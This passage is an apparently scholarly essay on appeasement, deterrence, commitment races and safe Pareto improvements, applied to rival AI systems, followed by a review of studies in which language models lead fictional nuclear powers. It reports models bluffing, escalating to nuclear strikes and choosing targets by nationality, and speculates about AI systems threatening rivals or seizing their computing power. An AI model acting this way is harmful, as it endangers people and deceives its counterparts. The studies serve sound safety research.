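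Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, dispute this. They distinguish concessions meant to resolve a grievance, to calm a lesser rival so as to concentrate on a greater one, and to buy time. They think Britain was mainly buying time. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight eventually. By 1936 these leaders believed that the military balance had shifted in Germany's favour and that rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, challenged this reading, so historians have not settled what the British were trying to do.

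If Ripsman and Levy are right, the 1930s are weaker evidence that concessions fail to satisfy aggressors, because British leaders were not counting on satisfying Hitler. The period bears more on whether delaying war was worth the concessions. Britain gained fighter aircraft and radar stations, but Germany was rearming too, and it acquired Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories. Delay helps only the side that is gaining strength faster, so an AI system whose rival was improving more quickly would be in a worse position after each year it postponed conflict.

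In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) found that German leaders judged Allied threats by the military balance, believing them while it favoured the Allies and dismissing them once it favoured Germany. They did not rely on whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments, which is evidence against the common view that Munich convinced Hitler that later threats were bluffs.

His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility*, tested the same idea on American and British decisions during the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958–1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet Western officials took its threats more seriously as its power grew. The same officials worried constantly about their own reputation. In *Calculating Credibility* (Press, 2005), he concludes that leaders believe a threat when the other side has the power to carry it out and an important interest in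 doing so.

For an AI system, this would make what it concedes more important than the fact that it concedes. Giving up a disputed market might do little harm to its credibility, but handing over computing power would make all its later threats less believable, because it would have less to back them with.

Other evidence suggests that reputation does matter. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo note in War on the Rocks that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm. A critic replied in the same magazine that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's own statistics on disputes between states may not measure what the two researchers think they do. The critic added that Saddam Hussein believed an American threat and resisted anyway, so even a perfect reputation for firmness does not guarantee that threats will work.

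Some of this disagreement may come from looking at different stages of a dispute. Press studied leaders during crises, when they had fresh information about troops and interests. A record of concessions could matter earlier, when a government is deciding whom to challenge. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from British conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands. Britain's earlier concessions may have helped cause the war, even though they did not show how it would respond to an invasion.

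Fighting to look tough can also backfire. *Dovish Reputation Theory* argues, partly from survey experiments on the British public and members of Parliament, that a war can leave a country weary and less willing to fight again, and that foreign governments notice. AI systems might not grow weary, but a war could still leave them short of weapons and energy.

### When a strong defender gives way

Game theory formalizes the case for fighting early with the example of a chain of shops that faces possible competitors in many towns. The chain may start a costly price war in the first town, because giving in would show the other competitors that it is reluctant to fight. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) shows that this reasoning can fail when fighting uses up the resources needed for later fights.

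Suppose an empire collects 15 from each of two provinces, and a fight costs each side 10. A strong empire that fights a rebellious province still collects its 15, while a weak one gets nothing. The provinces think there is a 70 per cent chance the empire is strong. Each fight halves what a strong empire could collect in the next fight.

If the first province rebels and a strong empire fights, the empire gains 5 after costs. It could then collect only 7.5 from the second province, which is not worth a fight costing 10, so the second province stops paying. If the empire instead lets the first province go, it keeps its full strength. The second province would then have a 70 per cent chance of losing 25 if it rebelled, an average loss of 17.5, so it prefers to pay 15. The empire ends up with 15 by giving way and 5 by fighting. Because a strong empire would also give way, the concession does not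 reveal weakness.

Treisman illustrates this with Britain's concessions to the United States between 1895 and 1902, over the borders of Venezuela and Alaska and over a Central American canal. Britain had more dangerous rivals elsewhere, and at one point had 300,000 troops in South Africa. The concessions did not make Britain look harmless. In 1898, two years after giving way over Venezuela, it mobilised the Royal Navy against a French expedition at Fashoda in Sudan, and France backed down.

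Spain under Philip IV rarely accommodated its challengers, because his ministers treated almost every challenge as a test of prestige. When Spain intervened in Italy, its funding for the war in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured a Spanish treasure fleet. By 1640 Spain could not even deter revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

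These cases show that selective concessions can preserve deterrence, but Treisman says they are not a test of his theory, and he could have chosen others. His model also has limits that matter for AI. It concerns a defender with several challengers, whereas a system with only one serious rival has no later fight to save its strength for. It assumes that fighting weakens the winner, but an AI system that captured its rival's data centres might come out stronger. He also agrees that it is never rational to give way to a challenger that wants to destroy its opponent in one move.

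He also observes that yielding to a nuclear-armed North Korea would not suggest that the United States would yield to a country without nuclear weapons. This is true, but yielding would suggest to other countries that nuclear weapons were worth having. Likewise, a system that conceded only to rivals able to cause a catastrophe might keep its credibility with everyone else while encouraging them to acquire that ability.

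Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, reach a similarly mixed result in a model where a larger attack may follow a small one. Letting the small attack pass is a sign of strength in one equilibrium and, as critics of appeasement expect, a sign of weakness in another. There is little support in the history or the theory for a general rule that concessions always look weak, or that they never do.

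### Commitment races

Rivals can also exploit each other's fear of catastrophe by making themselves unable to back down. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out the window leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. In a commitment race, each side rushes to commit before the other does.

Two AI systems that rush in this way may lock in incompatible demands before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands conflicted. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a system might refuse to make this promise because it expects the other to exploit the promise by demanding more.

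If a system is known to be averse to conflict, its rival has more reason to commit first to a large demand. Suppose two systems would otherwise split 100 units equally. A system that commits first to demanding 80 gets them if its rival yields, but each loses 500 if the rival fights. If the rival yields 90 per cent of the time, committing is worth 22 on average, less than the 50 from an equal split. If the rival yields 99 per cent of the time, committing is worth about 74. Two systems that both want to avoid war, and both know this about each other, therefore each have a reason to commit before the other does.

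With the same numbers, a system does better to wait and look if there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that its rival has already made a commitment nobody can see yet. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) disputes that time pressure would force agents to commit so fast. Superhuman systems might well recognise the danger of rushing, but they would also need to be confident that their rivals had recognised it and were waiting too.

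A compulsory delay could help. Each side would announce its commitment and see the other's before deciding whether to make its own binding. But somebody would have to enforce the delay, and the systems might race to make the final decision instead.

### Small concessions and payments that can stop

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension without first negotiating an agreement. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. The first side keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, and makes larger concessions only if the other reciprocates.

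President Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The announcement was probably not the main cause of the treaty, since the three governments had already agreed to hold talks.

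The better an expansionist rival can imitate a peaceful one, the less a system learns from each response. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is expansionist. Suppose also that peaceful rivals return nine in ten small concessions, while expansionist ones return only half. After the rival has returned three in a row, the chance that it is expansionist falls to about 7 per cent. But if expansionist rivals also return nine in ten, the chance remains 30 per cent. Kydd's answer was to make the early concessions require enough sacrifice that only a peaceful rival would return them.

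A system can also make concessions that it can later withdraw. Suppose it gives a rival concessions worth 5 units a month while peace lasts, and the rival could gain 40 units by attacking. If the rival expects twenty more months of concessions, it would give up 100 units by attacking, so it keeps the peace. If it cares only about the next six months, it counts the loss as 30 units, which is less than the gain, so it attacks.

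*How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict* (2009) describes a more general result from the journal Economic Inquiry. When both sides hold the same beliefs, are equally patient and can divide what they are bargaining over finely enough, a series of small concessions can always avoid conflict, even though both know more will follow. The main danger arises when the likely winner is much less patient than the likely loser.

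Payments with a fixed end date become less effective as the date approaches. Once fewer than eight payments of 5 remain, the rival gains more by attacking, so the parties should renew the terms well before then. Payment in rented computing time could also let the rival become so strong that it no longer needed the payments. A frightened rival might see a sudden halt in payments as preparation for war, which would start the kind of spiral that the concessions were meant to prevent.

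### Fair claims and extortion

A system might remove most of the incentive for coercion by meeting reasonable claims and refusing to give in to threats. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the rival would still act the same way if it knew that nobody would ever offer it concessions to stop.

Suppose a rival plans a power station that will heat a river both systems use for cooling. If the rival wants the electricity, it would build the station even if nobody would pay it not to, and paying it to build elsewhere is an ordinary trade. If it has no use for the electricity and wants only the payment, the plan is extortion, and the rival probably wouldn't have tried it on a system known for refusing to pay.

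The test works less well when rivals can disguise their motives. A rival could invent a use for the electricity, or choose the river because it knew a neighbour might pay. The two sides may also sincerely disagree about what is fair. A system that classed every unwelcome demand as extortion would in effect be practising firmness.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a system could accept some unfair demands but refuse often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. Suppose an equal split of 100 is fair, the rival demands 60, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If the system accepts four times in five, the rival gets 48 on average, which is less than the 50 it could get by asking for a fair share.

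If a refusal instead leads to a war in which each side loses 500, the system has to refuse only one demand in fifty to bring the rival's average result down to 48.8. So when war would be terrible for both sides, a system can discourage exploitation by refusing only occasionally.

This depends on the rival having as much to lose. If the system would lose 500 in a war but the rival would end at zero, perhaps because it had secure backups, the system would have to refuse more than one unfair demand in six to discourage them, losing more than 83 on average per demand. Small risks also accumulate if the rival sincerely thinks 60 is fair and keeps demanding it. With a 2 per cent chance of war in each dispute, the chance of at least one war passes 50 per cent after 35 disputes. If the war would be irreversible, that risk may be too great to accept for the sake of discouraging unfair demands.

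### Making a failure to agree less destructive

Another approach keeps each side's demands the same but changes what happens if they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Some old customs are rough precedents, such as having two champions fight in place of their armies.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, each commission would raise an army, because a country with an army can invade one without. In the safer version, the countries tell their commissions to send only their leaders.

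| What the commissions do | Result with armies | Result without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | War, −5 each | No war, 1 each |
| One demands, the other does not | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each |

The countries also tell their commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −5. Otherwise each commission would always make the demand, because doing so would now be harmless, and a country that would have won the whole desert could end up with less. With this instruction, the commissions face the same choices as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that they should make the same decisions.

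Suppose both countries would make demands 20 per cent of the time, each would be the only one to demand 30 per cent of the time, and neither would demand the remaining 20 per cent of the time. Each country averages −0.2 with armies and 1 without them. The countries do not need to know these percentages to agree. Removing the armies makes a clash 6 units better for each country and changes nothing else, so neither loses by agreeing, however often they would have clashed.

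The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a way for AI systems to make failed bargaining less destructive. In its example, one system demands half the influence over the goals of a jointly built successor. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both keep their demands, but agree that if bargaining fails they will struggle for control without doomsday devices. They could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war. Unlike ordinary accommodation, such an agreement does not reward the more aggressive side with a larger share.

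The arrangement becomes less safe if it changes what the parties ask for. A system that expects a clash to be harmless may demand more from the start, and a cautious rival may then refuse to take part. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, identify conditions under which each party would still choose to join. Roughly, each side accepts only fallback outcomes that leave the other no better off than if the first had conceded completely, so neither gains by forcing a breakdown. Each party then does at least as well as if it had fully conceded. But the result assumes that the parties commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and rivals may not allow such checks.

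Safety rules could also accidentally prevent these arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. Hasty commitments could have the same effect, so the Center plans to test whether current models recommend them.

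Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make such a change possible in many more situations. In their approach, the players first play a symbolic version of the game, for instance by writing their moves on paper. Binding commitments then turn the symbolic result into real actions and payments.

In one version of Chicken, two players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede without a side payment, but conceding creates a larger total to share. With side payments, the players can move every result halfway towards 5, so that they get −2 each if both dare and 4 each if both swerve, while a lone swerver gets 3. Their incentives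 to dare or swerve stay the same because every payoff changes by the same rule.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from three moves per player to nine. Allowing payments made improvements of this symbolic kind larger and far more common. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they gave the players more ways to divide the gains. Random games are also a poor guide to how often real crises would allow an improvement, since rivals may have nothing to pay with that is comparable in value to what they could lose.

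Even an ideal arrangement needs protection against cheating. In the desert example, a country that secretly raised an army against an unarmed neighbour would get 5, the most it could get, while the neighbour would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each country's instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, which works only if both can read the instructions and trust the commissions to follow them. An AI-enforced treaty might provide that assurance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies arrangements based on promises that others can verify afterwards, but that would be too late if the hidden army had already won.

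## How do current AI models behave in simulated crises?

The evidence so far about threats and concessions comes from theory and from human governments. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of fictional countries and recorded what they do. None of these models is superhuman, but companies may build more capable systems by similar methods, and those systems may behave in some of the same ways.

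For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran wargames with five models. All five escalated, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

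### Payne's nuclear crises

A later tournament gave models many more chances to threaten, concede and learn about a rival. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

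On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push its action one to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the escalation was accidental.

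Eight of the options were conciliatory, including symbolic gestures, a ceasefire proposal and surrender. The models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne concludes that no model ever chose accommodation, but returning the forces was a mild form of it if accommodation also includes forgoing an advantage.

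The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

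The figures for limited nuclear use may be too high, because threats against cities rank above a limited strike and so count towards them.

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one game, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of several tactical strikes, three steps below. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate.

GPT-5.2's final warning shows how firmness can start a war that nobody chooses, because any accident would have turned that warning into all-out war. If each such warning carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a player that issues seven of them will more likely than not start a war.

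### What restraint and threats achieved

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, usually using much less force than its rivals. Claude, its opponent in three of them, kept up the pressure and wrote that GPT-5.2 undermined its own threats by repeatedly de-escalating. This is some evidence that rivals exploit visible restraint.

But GPT-5.2 was a poor example of accommodation. It made 241 conditional threats over the whole tournament, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to carry them out, so its rivals may have been exploiting empty threats. The scoring also penalised restraint. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got five points ahead won. A restrained player would therefore lose ground even if its rival hadn't noticed its restraint.

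Restraint worked better when both sides practised it. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost territory.

A game between Claude and Gemini had a more mixed result. Each side received a warning that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude doubted the intelligence and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini de-escalated in response, but Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won.

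Threats also had a poor record, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of 285 explicit conditional threats. But Payne counts a threat as a failure if the rival stayed at the same level, even though deterrence is meant to prevent further escalation. A fair test would also compare this rate with how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened.

Payne argues that credible threats can accelerate conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. If this happened generally, making threats more believable could make war more likely, which would count against firmness.

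The claim depends heavily on that one game. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible and avoided nuclear war for 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and crossed the nuclear threshold on the first turn. Credibility itself probably mattered less than what a player was credibly committed to doing, since a reputation for restraint invites a different response than a reputation for attacking.

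### When defeat became final

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a deadline made defeat final. It won six of its eight deadline games against other models and reached the level of limited nuclear use in every one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when it could not recover from losing. This was the tournament's closest test of irreversible loss, and the result does not favour accommodation. Greater aggression makes sense if permanent defeat is worse than the risks of escalation, as in the earlier comparison between permanent domination and war.

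The evidence is thin, though. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random over its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time. The deadline games also used different stories. One included a warning that defeat would end the nation's independence and an instruction to consider all options. Some of the change may have come from that warning rather than from the deadline.

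### Did the game make catastrophe costly enough?

The tournament was a weak test of whether fear of catastrophe should lead to concessions. Payne describes it as zero-sum, so a concession could only hurt the side that made it, whereas the argument for accommodation concerns wars that both sides would do better to avoid.

A game could end in mutual destruction, but only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. This never happened, and every game had a winner. Nuclear strikes could destroy up to 70 per cent of a side's conventional forces in one turn, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. In terms of the earlier decision model, the rules made *W* small compared with *E*.

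The scenarios discouraged concessions. Players were told in one that backing down would cause a cascade of defections by allies, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. They were in effect told that the deterrence model was correct, so their refusal to make concessions is weak evidence of what they would do against a frightened rival.

The players also had assigned personalities. One leader was cautious and worried about appearing weak, and the other was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne had every model play both leaders, and the models still differed from one another, so the roles did not fully explain their behaviour. But losing had no lasting consequence for the models, and they might behave differently if they controlled real weapons or had goals that a war could permanently defeat.

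Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about many of the patterns. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested.

### Advice without a game to win

Models look much more restrained when they answer separate questions and have no score to improve. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each model every version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

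Payne's results differ partly because they count games instead of single decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, chose nuclear use or a higher level of escalation in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's tournament. The rival, the score and the accumulating losses may explain much of the remaining gap.

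The benchmark also included a rough test of higher stakes. Some versions of a scenario added a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised the share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not significantly lower it for any model. Higher stakes again made some models more forceful, but the mention of a strike may itself have influenced them. A threat to the state's survival could also be a reason to fight as well as a reason to avoid war.

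Questions about arms control came closer to testing mutual concessions. GLM-4.7 refused to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56 per cent. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of these questions and let the models reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. Models that seem uncooperative in a forced choice may therefore be willing to make the kind of reciprocal concessions Osgood recommended.

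The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time on average) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). A rival that inferred such a model's intentions from one decision could easily be wrong.

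### Cooperation in simpler games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied exploitation without a nuclear scenario. They had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with simple programs such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. Strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase.

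OpenAI's models cooperated readily, which proved disastrous in hostile settings, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and often cooperated again after a rival had exploited it, but it still did better than OpenAI's model when the two met. These results favour accommodation that responds to the rival's behaviour over unconditional cooperation.

These were small, older models, and the game made forgiveness fairly safe. A betrayed player lost a few points, and in most tournaments another round usually followed. Against an opponent that defects forever after a betrayal, cooperation is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another round. A system that could lose everything in one betrayal could not safely copy Claude's approach.

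*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a game in which any attack ended play, so nobody could retaliate later or recover. The best outcome for a player was attacking a passive rival, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while doing nothing. Across four models, 65 per cent of two-player games ended in war, rising to 81 per cent with three players. When two players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war.

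Allowing players to exchange messages reduced war to 42.5 per cent of games. With or without messages, nearly all wars began in the first period, before either player could have read a message from the other. The prospect of messages alone seems to have made some players wait. But Chupilkin gave the models only a ranking of the outcomes, which did not show whether mutual attack was slightly or catastrophically worse than peace.

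*GT-HarmBench* (2026) provides the best evidence that the prospect of a shared catastrophe discourages models from fighting. It tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In those structured like Chicken, both players cooperated 77 per cent of the time. Even models that often defected in prisoner's dilemmas tended to cooperate in Chicken.

Some of this caution may be a fixed habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in games where each player can give something up to avoid a shared loss. Some versions included scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a waste. Contributing nothing would have maximised a model's score in those versions, but every model contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. A rival could exploit a model that makes concessions without checking whether they still reduce the danger.

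### Why the models escalate, and whether newer ones still do

Researchers do not yet appear to have repeated Payne's full tournament with models from late 2026. The closest attempt is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* by League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In their simulations, AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first two versions, even though one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons in the second. In the third, the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

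League and Dawson suggest that the goals set by a game may cause much of the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so it is unclear which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one unchanged model to separate the effect of the goals from that of the move format.

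Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' behavior comes from their training data. Models learn from strategic writing that discusses threats and resolve at length but has much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely become training data.

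Both explanations could be true. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. If models also repeat familiar stories about nuclear crises, a game that casts them as Cold War leaders may lead them to make Cold War threats. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

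An informal test of newer models suggests that small changes still have large effects. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, both from the same company.

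### What this can tell us about superhuman systems

None of these experiments changed whether a loss was reversible while keeping everything else the same. A direct test could use a single crisis and vary two facts: whether the sides could rebuild after a war, and whether a side could later recover what it had conceded. A model that followed the argument for accommodation would concede most when the sides could not rebuild but could recover concessions, and least when the reverse was true. Researchers would need about 430 games in each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share of games with a concession.

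Even that experiment would show only the habits of particular models, which more capable systems might not share. *GT-HarmBench* found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how well the players did together, so there is little basis for predicting whether superhuman systems will be more peaceful or more aggressive. Superhuman systems might also be able to inspect copies of each other, sign a treaty that an AI would enforce, or agree to make a failed negotiation less destructive, none of which Payne's players could do.

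The experiments are more useful as a warning to developers. A model that seems peaceful in one test may not remain so when it faces permanent defeat, and it may not consider even a symbolic concession. If more capable systems inherit these tendencies, they might enter a serious crisis before anyone has corrected the problem.
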